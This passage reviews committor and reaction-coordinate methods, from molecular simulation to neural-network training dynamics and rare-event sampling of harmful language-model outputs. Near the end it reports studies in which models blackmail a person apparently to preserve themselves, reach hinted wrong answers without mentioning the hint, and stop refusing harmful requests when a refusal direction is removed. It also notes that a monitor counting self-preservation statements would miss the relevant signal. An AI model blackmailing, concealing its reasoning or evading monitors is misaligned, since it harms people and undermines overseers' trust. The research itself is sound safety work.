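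With such a high barrier, the committor is almost a step function, so a network could predict it correctly for most configurations and still be wrong about the mechanism. The logit spreads out the values near 0 and 1. Committors of 0.001 and 0.01 differ by only 0.009, but their logits are −6.9 and −4.6. The researchers spread their shooting points roughly evenly from z = −20 to z = 20.

They checked the network on more than 400 structures from an independent run, with 400 new shooting outcomes for each. The predictions were accurate for committors between 0.02 and 0.98. Outside that range, 400 outcomes are too few to test the predictions well. Pigeon and colleagues show that the relative error of shooting grows as the committor q shrinks, so measuring a committor of 0.001 to within 10% would take 100,000 runs.

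### Learning the committor with a bias

Michele Parrinello's group at the Italian Institute of Technology learns the committor without shooting, by minimising a version of the Dirichlet energy from the variational principle. Peilin Kang, Trizio and Parrinello introduced the approach in 2024, and *Ceci n'est pas un committor, yet it samples like one* (Trizio, Rossi and Parrinello, 2026) describes it. The training error combines ⟨|∇q|²⟩, the equilibrium average of the squared gradient of q with respect to the atomic coordinates, scaled by mass, with a penalty for any value of q other than 0 in A and 1 in B.

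The gradient is large only near the top of the barrier, where an ordinary simulation collects almost no data. The group therefore adds a bias built from the current estimate of q:

V = −λ kT ln(|∇q|² + ε)

Here λ sets the strength of the bias, and ε keeps the logarithm finite. The bias is lowest where q changes fastest. For a particle diffusing along a single coordinate with constant friction, the slope of the committor is proportional to exp(F/kT), so with λ = 1 and negligible ε the bias equals −2F plus a constant. Adding it to F gives −F plus a constant, so a 10 kT barrier becomes a 10 kT well and the simulation settles at the transition state.

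A simulation that never leaves the barrier top can't measure the free energies of A and B. A later version adds a second bias, a relative of metadynamics, along the logit z. The procedure is then:

1. Train the network on the configurations collected so far. At the start, these may be only short simulations inside A and inside B.
2. Simulate with both biases.
3. Reweight the new configurations to undo both biases, and train again.

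The gradient takes the most computation. If the descriptors count water molecules or measure the order of a crystal, each one depends on hundreds of atoms, and training must account for how every atom affects it.

### Giving up the exact committor

Trizio, Rossi and Parrinello remove this cost by minimising

⟨|∇_d q|⁴⟩

where the gradient is now with respect to the descriptors d. Their justification is an inequality. By the chain rule, |∇q|² is a sum of products, each combining a factor that depends only on the descriptors with a factor that depends only on the network. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

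⟨|∇q|²⟩² ≤ (a constant fixed by the descriptors) × ⟨|∇_d q|⁴⟩

Training lowers a ceiling on the right quantity, which is not the same as minimising the quantity itself.

With a single descriptor that measures position directly, the function that minimises the new criterion can be worked out by hand. Its slope is proportional to exp(F/3kT), whereas the true committor's is proportional to exp(F/kT), so the learned function rises as if the barrier were a third of its height. For a 12 kT barrier, the learned function is 55 times as steep at the top as in the valley, while the committor is 163,000 times as steep. The learned function still increases all the way from A to B, so in one dimension it orders configurations exactly as the committor does. With several descriptors, the order can change too, and the surface where the function equals 1/2 can move off the true transition state.

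Trizio and colleagues tested the method on four systems. For alanine dipeptide, the free energies were almost indistinguishable from those obtained by biasing phi and psi, and training was about three times faster than with the original criterion. The extra sampling near the barrier was slightly off-centre because the transition state had moved, and one further round with the original criterion improved this. In tropolone, a ring-shaped molecule, a proton moves between two equivalent oxygens, so the free-energy difference must be zero by symmetry. The simulations converged to zero.

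The method saved more computation in systems where many atoms matter. For a small molecule entering a cup-shaped host in water, the network needed only 12 counts of nearby water molecules, and training took about 100 times less computation. Starting from data on the pure liquid and the pure crystal, the method also crystallised silicon repeatedly at 1,700 K, close to its melting point, and correctly gave both phases the same free energy.

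These are mainly tests of free energies, and a coordinate can give correct free energies without being the committor. Trizio and colleagues acknowledge that the approximate version loses the feature that makes the original useful for studying mechanisms. They suggest exploring with the approximate version and then switching to the exact criterion.

### Breaking the circle

A network needs examples of crossings to learn a good coordinate, but an enhanced-sampling simulation needs a good coordinate to produce crossings. Iteration can solve this problem because the first coordinate doesn't have to be good. In the first round of the silicon calculation, the network could learn only to tell liquid from crystal, as a discriminant does. But pushing the simulation along that coordinate can produce a few awkward crossings, which supply the first data from the barrier, and each round then improves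 the next.

Leaving out hand-picked descriptors does not remove the problem. In *From Atoms to Dynamics*, Contreras Arredondo, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a network directly on atomic coordinates. Their rates for three small systems were 1.5 to 4.3 times the reference values, which is consistent with an imperfect trial committor, since it overestimates rates. But the crossings in those systems came from simulations biased along familiar variables, such as the lengths of the two bonds that form in a reaction, and the researchers acknowledge that what the network learns depends to some extent on that choice. Their fourth system, the protein Trp-cage, needed no bias because they had a 208-microsecond trajectory from D. E. Shaw's group.

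Iteration fails when the first rounds find one route and miss another. Suppose the barrier on the missed route is 2 kT lower. With equal prefactors, that route carries 7.4 times as much traffic as the one found. A network trained on the found route will bias the next simulation towards it, so more data will come from there and the procedure will appear to converge. The estimated rate will be about 12% of the true one. The variational principle can't be used to detect this error, because it rules out rates that are too low only if the averages include every configuration at its equilibrium weight. Here the missing configurations lower the estimated rate, which makes the result look better.

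Machine-guided path sampling has a similar weakness. The retinal study considered only one of the two ways the bond can turn, and the researchers saw a single pathway within the range of angles they sampled. They note that the procedure may restrict exploration in directions other than progress along the committor.

Pigeon and colleagues combine learning with adaptive multilevel splitting. This method starts many trajectories in A, discards those that have made the least progress according to the current committor estimate, and replaces them with branches from those that got further. It starts from the two end states and needs no initial path. A bad estimate makes the method less efficient but adds no force to the molecule, so the statistics stay correct in the limit of many trajectories. They have so far tested it on two-dimensional landscapes, including one with a winding path, and leave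 real reactions for later work.

### Asking which inputs matter

The final retinal network has 797,185 parameters for a molecule of 80 atoms. It predicts where each configuration will go, but nobody can read a mechanism from its parameters. The most common way to explain such a network is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributes to the output.

Mori and colleagues review their own work with two such methods. LIME makes many small changes to one configuration's inputs and fits a linear formula to the network's responses. SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs with a rule from game theory. Suppose the output is 0 when neither of two angles is known, 2 when only phi is known, 1 when only theta is known, and 5 when both are known. Phi adds 2 if it is learned first and 4 if it is learned second, so its share is the average, 3. Theta's share is 2, and the two shares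 add up to the full output of 5.

For alanine dipeptide in vacuum, the group estimated committors for 2,000 configurations from 100 short runs each and trained a network on the sines and cosines of 45 dihedral angles. For held-out configurations with a predicted committor near 1/2, the distribution of measured committors peaked at 1/2. Phi contributed most near the two end states and theta contributed most at the transition state, consistent with the earlier finding that phi and psi are not enough. Ten networks with different layer sizes gave nearly the same attributions. However, a linear formula passed the same test and also ranked phi and theta highest. The network's advantage was that its attributions could change along the reaction.

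Explanations also depend on the network's inputs. Contreras Arredondo and colleagues, whose network takes atomic positions, found that the four atoms defining phi mattered most. Kresse and colleagues used distances between atoms and a different measure, the gradient of the learned variable. Their strongest signal at the barrier was the approach of a hydrogen and an oxygen that form a hydrogen bond. These results may describe the same motion, but a chemist would explain it differently depending on which one they saw.

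The method gave less trustworthy results for sodium and chloride ions separating in water. The network had 1,296 inputs describing the water around the ions. Configurations that it placed at the transition state had measured committors spread widely between 0 and 1, with no clear peak at 1/2. The attribution method still ranked the inputs, with the oxygens close to the sodium at the top. This ranking may well be right, since it agrees with the path-sampling study by Wilke and colleagues, but it describes a network that did not identify the transition state. Mori and colleagues plotted the measured committors against the top inputs and found a clear boundary where the average was 1/2, though an average of 1/2 is weaker evidence than a histogram test.

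Sparse surrogates replace the ranking with a small model. The researcher fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour near one configuration and adds a penalty for each input the formula uses. If a one-input formula has an error of 0.20 and a three-input formula an error of 0.05, a penalty of 0.1 per input gives totals of 0.30 and 0.35, so the one-input formula is preferred. In 2024, Shams Mehdi and Pratyush Tiwary proposed treating this trade-off like a free energy, with a parameter resembling temperature that sets how heavily complexity is penalized. Because the surrogate is fitted to the network, a good fit is evidence only about the network. Testing whether the surrogate also describes the molecule requires new trajectories.

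### A short formula for retinal

The retinal study also looked for a formula. The researchers first replaced each of the network's inputs in turn with random numbers and measured how much the network's error grew. Only the cosines of the four dihedral angles that describe the twist about the reacting double bond stood out. Two other angles, which measure how far the carbon atoms bend out of the plane, had little effect, although this bending is a central part of the mechanism. These angles are zero in the cis form, at the transition state and in the trans form, so they don't show how far the reaction has gone. Low importance is therefore not evidence that a motion plays no part. The four twist angles also add up to 360°, so randomising one of them produces shapes that no molecule can have.

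Symbolic regression then searched for formulas built from these four cosines, by mutating and combining candidates and keeping the best at each length. The shortest useful result was

z = 6.22 cos θ₄

where θ₄ is one of the four angles. At 90° this gives z = 0 and a committor of 1/2, and 10° nearer the cis form it gives 0.25. A formula with two angles was z = −5.76 (cos θ₁ + cos θ₂). The longest of the three used all four angles and multiplied some of the cosines together.

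All three formulas placed the transition state correctly, but the one-angle and two-angle formulas implied that θ₁ and θ₂ turn together. In the simulated crossings, θ₁, which involves only heavy atoms, turned first. Then θ₂, which includes a light hydrogen atom, swung quickly across near the transition state, and θ₁ finished turning. Only the four-angle formula reproduced this sequence. Its error was 8% lower than that of the two-angle formula, but the researchers warn that the error does not reliably show whether a formula captures the mechanism. The free-energy surface does not show the sequence either, because its lowest path is a straight line along which both angles turn together. The researchers attribute the difference between this path and the simulated crossings to the speed of the crossing, which leaves the moving atoms no time to exchange energy with the rest of the molecule.

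The researchers fitted the formulas to the shooting outcomes, then compared them with committors from fresh shooting on structures left out of the fit, a stricter check than agreement with the network. Only the four-angle formula came close to the network's accuracy. The numerical comparison left out 175 of the 438 test structures because none of their runs reached the trans form, which made the measured logit undefined. The test structures also came from the same sampling method and the same direction of rotation, so the test could not reveal a route that the method had missed. The researchers report a histogram test for the predicted transition states as a group, in which 145 structures had an average committor of 0.506, but no separate test for the structures that each formula places at q = 1/2.

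Retinal is a favourable case because the reaction happens around a single bond. Contreras Arredondo and colleagues analysed their network for Trp-cage folding and found importance spread more evenly over the atoms. They plotted the committor against distances between the four highest-ranked atoms, but had no reference committor to compare it with. A protein's committor may have no formula short enough for a person to understand.

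## Do neural networks have collective variables of their own?

The retinal researchers had to search for a formula to see what their network had learned. Others have tried to use a few numbers to describe networks themselves, which change in three ways. During training, the parameters (the weights and offsets) change with every batch of examples. When a trained network processes an input, the parameters stay fixed and the activations change from layer to layer. When a language model writes, its activations also change from one sentence to the next. In all three cases, as with molecules, a coordinate is good if systems that share its value have nearly the same future.

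### Training that closes on a few overlaps

Take the simplest network, a single unit that multiplies N inputs x by N weights w and adds up the results to give w·x. It learns to imitate a second unit with fixed weights B, whose squares add up to 1. Researchers call the two units the student and the teacher. The inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. After each example, the program changes the student's weights by

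(η/N)(B·x − w·x) x

where η is the learning rate. Two overlaps are enough to follow this process: R = w·B, which measures how well the student lines up with the teacher, and Q = w·w, the student's squared length. The average squared error is E = 1 − 2R + Q. If α is the number of examples seen divided by N, then for very large N

dR/dα = η(1 − R)

dQ/dα = 2η(R − Q) + η²E

The right-hand side does not depend on any individual weight. Combining the equations gives dE/dα = −η(2 − η)E. With η = 1, the error falls to 37% of its starting value after N examples and to 5% after 3N. With η above 2, the error grows.

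The equations close because w·x and B·x are sums of many random terms, so they follow a joint bell curve whose shape depends only on R and Q. Random differences between examples also average out. With N = 10,000 inputs, for instance, the squared length of an example typically differs from its mean by 1.4%. In the limit of large N, the dropped variables therefore add neither memory nor noise to the equations, which hardly ever happens with a molecule.

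David Saad and Sara Solla derived equations of this kind in 1995 for networks with several nonlinear hidden units, meaning units between the input and the output. For three student units learning from three teacher units, the equations track 15 overlaps, however many inputs there are. The solutions include plateaus, where the error barely falls because every student unit overlaps equally with all the teacher units. The error falls again once each student unit specialises in one teacher unit. Physicists call the overlaps order parameters. Their current values determine their later values, which is not required of a molecular order parameter.

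*High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (Cui, 2024) reviews later work on networks with few hidden units and very many inputs, now including autoencoders and attention layers (the parts of a language model that combine information from different tokens). It mostly covers the final trained network rather than how the network changes during training. Large language models are far from this setting because they have thousands of units per layer and their inputs are not random numbers.

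Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, allow any number of units but assume that training starts from weights near zero. Because the units in a layer are interchangeable, the output of a smooth network depends, to leading order, on a matrix M, which adds up the pairwise products of each unit's weights over all units. Another term depends on the sum of the weights, but it vanishes for most common designs. They prove that M and this sum together obey closed equations in this approximation.

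M can be large. For units with 1,000 input weights and one output weight, it has about half a million distinct entries. The description becomes simple only when the data have a special structure, so that M splits into separate modes that grow one after another. If the modes don't compete, each grows roughly as dz/dt = gz(1 − z). Two modes with growth rates g of 1 and 0.5, both starting at one millionth of their final size, reach half that size at times 13.8 and 27.6, with a long plateau between them. If they start at 0.01 instead, the times are 4.6 and 9.2, and the two rises overlap. Ziyin and colleagues derive sudden drops in error and smooth power laws from the same equations, and report that simulations of several architectures confirm both.

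The approximation is weakest at describing attention's most important function, choosing which tokens to draw on. The weights that determine this choice do not appear at leading order, so an attention layer averages over all tokens.

### Measuring an ordinary training run

Without closed equations, researchers have to propose variables and see how they behave. Tovey, Krippendorf and colleagues (2024), in *Collective variables of neural networks*, start from the neural tangent kernel, a matrix with one row and one column for each example:

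Θ_pi = Σ_k (∂f(x_p)/∂θ_k)(∂f(x_i)/∂θ_k)

where f is the network's output and θ_k its parameters. Each entry gives how strongly a small training step on example i changes the output for example p. They summarise the matrix with its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and its entropy, −Σ λ ln λ, where the λ are its eigenvalues scaled to add up to 1. If training on either of two examples leaves the other unaffected, and both have equal diagonal entries, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If every step changes both outputs equally, it is 0.

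They tracked these numbers in networks ranging from small digit classifiers to a transformer (the standard design for language models) trained on Ancient Greek. Entropy usually dropped early, along with the error. It then stayed low in small networks but rose again in larger ones, and they propose this rise as the mark of a deep learning regime. The trace grew throughout training.

These curves are like plots of a collective variable along a trajectory. They show that the variable changes during the process, but not that it determines what happens next. The entropy and trace cannot determine how fast the network learns next, because neither depends on the direction of the error. If the scaled eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the network learns nine times faster when the error lies along the first eigenvector than when it lies along the second, but the entropy and trace are the same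 in both cases.

*Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) derives the variables from the training run. The method saves the parameters at intervals, computes the change from each checkpoint to the next, and finds the directions in parameter space that best account for these changes. Each direction is a mode, in which many parameters move in fixed proportion. The method then calculates how much each mode changed the network's output.

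To test the modes, Honarvar trained a small transformer to find an earlier appearance of a token and predict what had followed it. Honarvar then repeated the training from the same initial weights, removing any motion along chosen modes from every update.

| Motion removed during training | Accuracy on new examples at step 7,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 95.7% |
| The leading mode | 29.8% |
| The leading three | 21.5% |
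| The leading five | 38.6% |
| As many modes with similar parameter motion but less effect on the output | 86–89% |
| The leading modes with their parameters shuffled within each block of weights | about 96% |

This is stronger evidence than a fit. Learning needed those directions, at least within the time allowed, much as a reaction needs a molecular coordinate if it almost stops when that coordinate is held fixed. The result doesn't show that the directions are enough. A test closer to shooting would take networks with the same mode amplitudes but different remaining parameters, train them further, and compare the results. The modes also come from a finished run with the same starting weights, and Honarvar has not tested whether other runs share them.

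The results for Pythia-70M, a public language model with 70 million parameters, show that a good fit can still give wrong predictions. R² measures the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, with 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than predicting the average. Twenty modes reproduced the change in the model's scores for possible next tokens with an R² of 0.967, but the highest-scoring token never matched the real model's. Keeping all the parameter changes, with the same numerical method, gave the right token 77% of the time, so most of the failure came from dropping modes. R² averages over 50,304 tokens, while the predicted token depends only on which score is highest. Force matching has the same weakness when averaging hides errors at a barrier.

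Fifty-one checkpoints give only 50 changes, so there can't be more than 50 modes, however complicated the training was. With 101 checkpoints, 80 of the 100 modes gave the right token 64% of the time. The five modes with the largest effect on the output gave an R² of 0.728, against 0.134 for the five with the most parameter motion. Choosing modes by parameter motion is the same mistake as using an autoencoder that keeps a protein's swinging tail because the tail moves the most.

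### What "memory" means between layers

Once training is over, we can treat the layer number as time. Venturi and Li (2022), in *The Mori-Zwanzig formulation of deep learning*, write the activations as

X_{n+1} = F_n(X_n) + ξ_n

where F_n is the computation in one layer and ξ_n is optional random noise. They study the expected value of some function u of the final activations, given the activations x at layer n:

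q_n(x) = E[u(X_L) | X_n = x]

If u is 1 for outputs of type B and 0 for all others, q_n is the probability that the output is of type B, so it is a committor for the network. It also satisfies the committor's averaging rule from one layer to the next. If the network has no noise, q_n is always 0 or 1, because the full activations determine the output.

Venturi and Li apply the Mori–Zwanzig projection to q. In their main example, the projection keeps only the part of q that is linear in the activations. The dropped part can still contribute to later steps of the calculation, and that contribution is the memory. Memory here links layers, not moments in a text or stages of training.

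For a single unit that computes tanh(wy) from an input y between −1 and 1, the dropped part is the difference between the function and its best straight-line fit. This difference is 0.09% of the function's typical size when w = 0.1 and 26% when w = 3. Venturi and Li capped the second-layer weights of a small two-layer network in a similar way and got a negligible memory term. If training does not limit the weights, the memory term is not guaranteed to be small.

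They also prove that memory fades exponentially with depth, whatever the weights, if each layer adds enough independent noise. In very wide networks, the noise has to range over about ±(n + 1/2) at layer n, while the activations before noise lie between −1 and 1. By layer 10, the noise would be about ten times as large as the signal. This is a sufficient condition, so memory in a particular network might fade with much less noise.

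A network with no memory is essentially equivalent to one with a single layer, so if memory is negligible, depth adds little. Atoms left out of the description of a molecule can relax and lose their influence, but activations left out of the description of a noiseless network are exact functions of the input and have no general tendency to lose theirs. The theory defines what a closed description across layers would require. Its numerical demonstration uses a two-layer network with one input, and the theory does not identify a short list of variables for a language model.

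### Sentences as steps of a trajectory

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) recorded eight language models reasoning through questions in text, for a total of about 9,800 trajectories and 40,000 steps from one sentence to the next. At the end of each sentence they saved the final-layer activations h, a list of about 2,000 numbers or more. Forty directions accounted for about half the variance.

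They first predicted the next h with one linear rule, which gave an R² of 0.51. The errors fell into clusters, so they allowed four regimes, each with its own rule:

h_{t+1} = h_t + V(M_z Vᵀh_t + b_z) + noise

Vᵀ extracts the 40 numbers from h, and V converts the predicted change back into activations. M_z and b_z define the rule for regime z, and the regime switches at random with fitted probabilities. R² on new trajectories rose to 0.68. Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the regimes correspond to phases such as breaking a problem into parts or getting stuck in a loop, but that is an interpretation of the clusters.

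The gain may be smaller than it looks. In the transfer tests, Carson and Reisizadeh compute R² from the 40 projected numbers only. If they did the same here, an R² of 0.68 means the model explains about a third of the total variance, and it can't be compared directly with 0.51, which came from a model of the full activations. They also report using forward–backward inference to infer the regimes, which normally uses later data too. If they used the sentence being predicted to infer its regime, the score is too high.

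The model depends on a closure assumption, meaning that changing the part of h outside the 40 directions should barely affect how h moves next. Carson and Reisizadeh require this effect to be much less than 1, but their bound on it includes a term they estimate at 0.50. Their formula gives 0.71 if the 40 directions hold exactly half the variance. So the bound doesn't support the assumption.

The 40 numbers can leave out half the variance and still be good coordinates, provided the dropped half doesn't influence their later values. Similarly, the distance between two ions leaves out nearly all the motion of the surrounding water, but would still be a good coordinate if the water did not affect the outcome. Regimes improved the score in a separate comparison, where a model with one regime scored 0.58 and the full model 0.74. A regime is an extra hidden variable, like those that stand in for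 a memory kernel, so the present 40 numbers may not be enough to predict their later values. They may instead be enough but follow a nonlinear rule, which four linear rules approximate better than one.

Even the full vector h would not close the equations exactly, because a language model computes each token from all the text before it, not just from the final-layer activations at the last sentence. The true state is therefore the text so far. This makes a committor test straightforward, since the program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. A researcher can generate many completions of each partial answer, count the outcomes, and check whether partial answers with the same 40 numbers have the same odds.

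Carson and Reisizadeh come closest to a committor test. They inserted misleading prompts into the reasoning of two models and measured at each step whether the model rated a false claim as true. Most trajectories stayed near rejection or moved sharply to acceptance. A predictor with three regimes correctly predicted which of the two a trajectory would end in for 88% of trajectories in one model and 85% in the other, compared with 68% and 65% for a standard recurrent network. But the data mixed trajectories with and without misleading prompts, and a predictor could score well just by telling these apart. A committor test would instead compare continuations of the same partial text.

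The fitted rules also transferred poorly. Rules fitted to Llama-2-70B on arithmetic problems scored 0.73 on those problems and 0.65 on a different task, but 0.48 on the same arithmetic problems with Mistral-7B. Any shared coordinate is therefore at best approximate.

### One direction for one behaviour

Other researchers look for a single number that controls one behaviour. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models. They computed a direction by taking the difference between the models' average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing the activations' component along this direction throughout the network largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones.

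The recipe resembles the discriminant methods that separate labelled molecular states, but the intervention also shows that the direction affects behaviour, which a fit alone would not. It doesn't show that the direction measures progress towards refusal, since pushing silicon along a variable that only distinguished liquid from crystal could also produce some crossings between the two.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) built directions in a model's activations for traits such as flattery, and tested whether the activation along a direction before a response predicted how strongly the response showed the trait. It did, but mostly because it distinguished prompts that encouraged the trait from prompts that discouraged it. The relation was weaker among prompts of the same type. In molecular terms, the direction identified the stable states better than it ranked the configurations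 between them.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found several directions that act independently, as well as cones in which every direction controls refusal. Two activations can therefore have the same value along one refusal direction and different values along another, so the value along a single direction does not determine whether the model will refuse.

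## Could a low-dimensional summary of a network miss a dangerous path?

A summary can predict nearly all of a language model's answers and still miss one that occurs once in a million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) notes that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day. To check a summary for such gaps, researchers need to know the probability that a partly written answer will end badly, called the committor.

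### The committor of an unfinished text

Let x be the prompt plus the text written so far, and let p(v | x) be the probability that the model writes token v next. Let q(x) be the probability that the finished text will have some named outcome, such as a threat. Then

q(x) = Σ_v p(v | x) q(x followed by v)

where q is 1 for finished texts with the outcome and 0 for the rest. Suppose the model continues with one token 90% of the time, after which the chance of a bad ending is 0.001, and with another 10% of the time, after which it is 0.05. Then q is 0.0009 + 0.005, or 0.0059, before the token is chosen. This is the averaging rule that the walker on five squares obeyed.

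Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, derive the same equation for masked diffusion language models, which start from blank text and fill in tokens over many steps. They call the probability a committor, after transition path theory. They also found that whether a text would succeed at a task was often settled while many of its tokens were still blank, so the committor can indicate the outcome before the visible text does.

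Researchers can estimate q(x) by shooting from x, as they do for molecules. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, did this for chains of reasoning, the text that some models write before they answer. They used a test scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a person, apparently to preserve themselves. They collected 20 chains that led to blackmail from each of four models and had the model write 100 new continuations from each sentence position. They compared the outcomes with and without each sentence. If the deleted idea reappeared later in a continuation, they resampled until it did not.

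Removing the content of sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the outcomes. The relative entropy was about 0.001 to 0.003, and for a yes-or-no outcome 0.003 is like moving the chance from 50% to 54%. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. A monitor that counted statements about self-preservation would therefore have tracked a poor reaction coordinate in this scenario. These effects are averages over many sentences, because 100 continuations give an error of about five percentage points for a single sentence.

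Macar and colleagues also measured a committor along whole chains. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 chains that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the first few sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. This increase was usually gradual, so someone looking for one bad sentence would usually not have found it.

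A hundred continuations are far too few to detect rare outcomes reliably. If the probability q of a harmful outcome is 0.001, all 100 will look harmless 90% of the time. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) used 16 continuations at each of 128 points in a long reasoning chain that solved a mathematics problem. The estimated chance of success varied between 0.62 and 1.00 early on and then stayed at 1. But if the true chance of failure at a later point were 5%, all 16 continuations would still succeed 44% of the time.

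### Splitting and merging

Weighted ensemble sampling reaches rarer outcomes by spending more continuations on promising texts. Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced it in 1996 for simulations of proteins binding to each other, and Liu and colleagues carried it over to language models. It works like this:

1. Start many copies of the empty answer, called walkers, with equal weights that add up to 1.
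2. Let the model extend every walker by a few tokens.
3. Sort the walkers into groups by some feature of the text or of the model's activations. Liu and colleagues call this feature a reaction coordinate.
4. In each group, add up the weights to get W. Draw n new walkers from the group's members, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight, and give every new walker the weight W/n.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the answers are nearly complete, let the model finish them, and add up the weights of those with the bad outcome.

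Suppose 98 of 100 equally weighted walkers are in an ordinary group and two are in a promising one, and each group should have 50 walkers. The two promising walkers are split into 50 copies with a weight of 0.0004 each, and the 98 ordinary ones are merged into 50 with a weight of 0.0196 each. The promising group still has a total weight of 0.02, but 25 times as many simulations now continue from it.

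The estimate is unbiased for any grouping because the sum of w·q over all walkers, where w is a walker's weight and q its committor, stays the same on average at every step. Extending the texts leaves the sum unchanged on average because of the averaging rule. Redrawing a group of total weight W does too, because each new walker has an expected committor of Σ(w/W)q over the group's old members, so n new walkers of weight W/n contribute Σwq on average, as before. The sum is the probability of the bad outcome at the start and the estimate at the end, so the estimate equals that probability on average.

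The grouping does affect how much the estimate varies. Suppose 100 walkers of equal weight share a group and only one has any real chance of a bad ending. If the program draws 100 new walkers, it loses that one with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. If that walker had its own group, the program could not lose it. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are many walkers, one part of the variance comes from differences in q within groups. The ideal grouping variable is thus the committor, as in molecular simulation.

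### Right on average, and usually zero

Liu and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. The prompt began a story about a girl who finds a huge cabinet, and the bad outcome was a continuation that a separate classifier scored as toxic. They estimated a reference probability of 1.24 × 10^-5 for this outcome from 1,048,576 ordinary samples. They ran each method 40 times with different random seeds and 14,336 samples per run. The table gives estimates in units of 10^-5, and its first row is calculated from the reference probability.

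| Grouping | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that returned zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary sampling, calculated) | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% |
| Toxicity score of the text so far | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% |
| Activations averaged over the text (layer 4), then the score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% |
| Activations at the last token (layer 3 and the final layer), then the score | 1.25 | 2.07 | 5.9% |

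The score alone was off by 50% on average, and the two groupings by activations were off by 4% and 1%. These percentages are weak evidence. Even averaged over 40 runs, the random grouping's estimate would vary by about 1.1 × 10^-5 by chance, and the score's by about 0.8 × 10^-5, so chance could explain both errors. The reference is also uncertain because it is based on only about 13 toxic stories.

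The spread of the estimates and the number of zeros are better evidence. With random groups, 91% of runs found no toxic story, and the rest overestimated the probability by a factor of about 20 on average. A poor coordinate therefore gives the right probability on average, but nearly every run gives zero. Someone who repeated the calculation ten times would get ten zeros about 40% of the time, so agreement between runs doesn't show that the estimate is right. The same is true of short simulations with a hidden barrier.

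The toxicity score is a poor guide early on because a short opening rarely contains anything toxic. Liu and colleagues therefore grouped the texts by activations first and switched to the score later. The best grouping was as precise as ordinary sampling with 2.16 times as many samples, but grouping by the score alone was only as precise as ordinary sampling with 0.38 times as many. Grouping by a mediocre coordinate was therefore less precise than ordinary sampling, even though it rarely missed the event completely.

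They also tried Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model trained to refuse harmful requests. In the three categories they report in most detail, the combined grouping was off by 14% to 26%, compared with 32% to 61% for the score alone. These outcomes had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, so the experiment did not test very rare events, and each result comes from only five runs.

### Cutting and regrowing a story

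Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied transition path sampling to a smaller TinyStories model. They treated a finished story of 100 tokens as the trajectory. Their program cuts the story at a random token, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. A language model can't generate text backwards, so only the part after the cut changes, which makes the method similar to one-way shooting.

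The aim is to sample stories with a probability proportional to

exp(−λφ) × (the model's own probability)

where φ is some score of the whole story and λ sets how strongly the sampler favours low or high scores. The model writes the new ending itself, so its probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule. For stories of equal length and evenly chosen cuts, the rule is

min(1, exp[−λ(φ_new − φ_old)])

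With λ = −1, which favours high scores, the sampler has a 37% chance of accepting a story that scores one point lower than the old one. Dorman and colleagues ran the sampler at several values of λ, reweighted the stories to remove the bias, and combined them into one distribution, as in umbrella sampling.

One of their scores was the automated readability index, which estimates the reading age a text requires and rises with the number of letters per word and words per sentence. A model trained on children's stories should rarely produce text that scores high. Using about 400 million generated tokens for each method, they measured probabilities with path sampling that were orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could measure. They also compared the full runs with the first half of each and found that some estimates in the tail changed by nearly as much as their own value, so they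 trust those only to the right order of magnitude.

The extreme stories were crudely written. Many repeated a syllable, as in one about a friend called "Trurururu" whose name kept growing. Nobody would write this, and the training stories had nothing like it, but the model gave such texts a fairly high probability. The sampler had found an unexpected way to produce the outcome the researchers specified.

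The calculations took about a billion tokens. Google reported processing about 10^15 tokens a month in 2025, or a billion every few seconds, although generating each token takes far more computation with a large model.

### Somebody has to name the outcome

Both methods need a program that recognises the bad outcome, just as path sampling of molecules needs defined end states. Dorman and colleagues add that a score doesn't guide the sampler if it is zero for almost every text. The researcher then has to build a smoother substitute that rises as a text gets closer to the outcome.

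Mistakes in the scorer matter more as the outcome gets rarer. If a harmful answer occurs once in a million and the scorer wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000, about 91% of the flagged answers are harmless. Harmful answers the scorer misses are not counted, however well the sampling works.

Weighted ensemble sampling works better when the definition of the outcome changes. The model writes every text with its ordinary probabilities, so the saved texts and weights give an unbiased estimate for any outcome defined later. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold after the runs, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10^-5 to 2.9 × 10^-4. Two methods that had learned to steer the model towards the original outcome gave estimates about 60% too low, while the groupings by activations gave estimates within about 2% of the reference. However, the new outcome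 included the old one. For an unrelated outcome, the estimate would still be unbiased, but the program might have merged away most of the texts leading to it.

### Simplified networks and unfamiliar inputs

These sampling methods run the original network. To understand a network, researchers often replace part of it with something simpler, and the simpler version can take a different path. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) showed this with small transformers trained to predict the type of the next closing bracket in sequences with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep.

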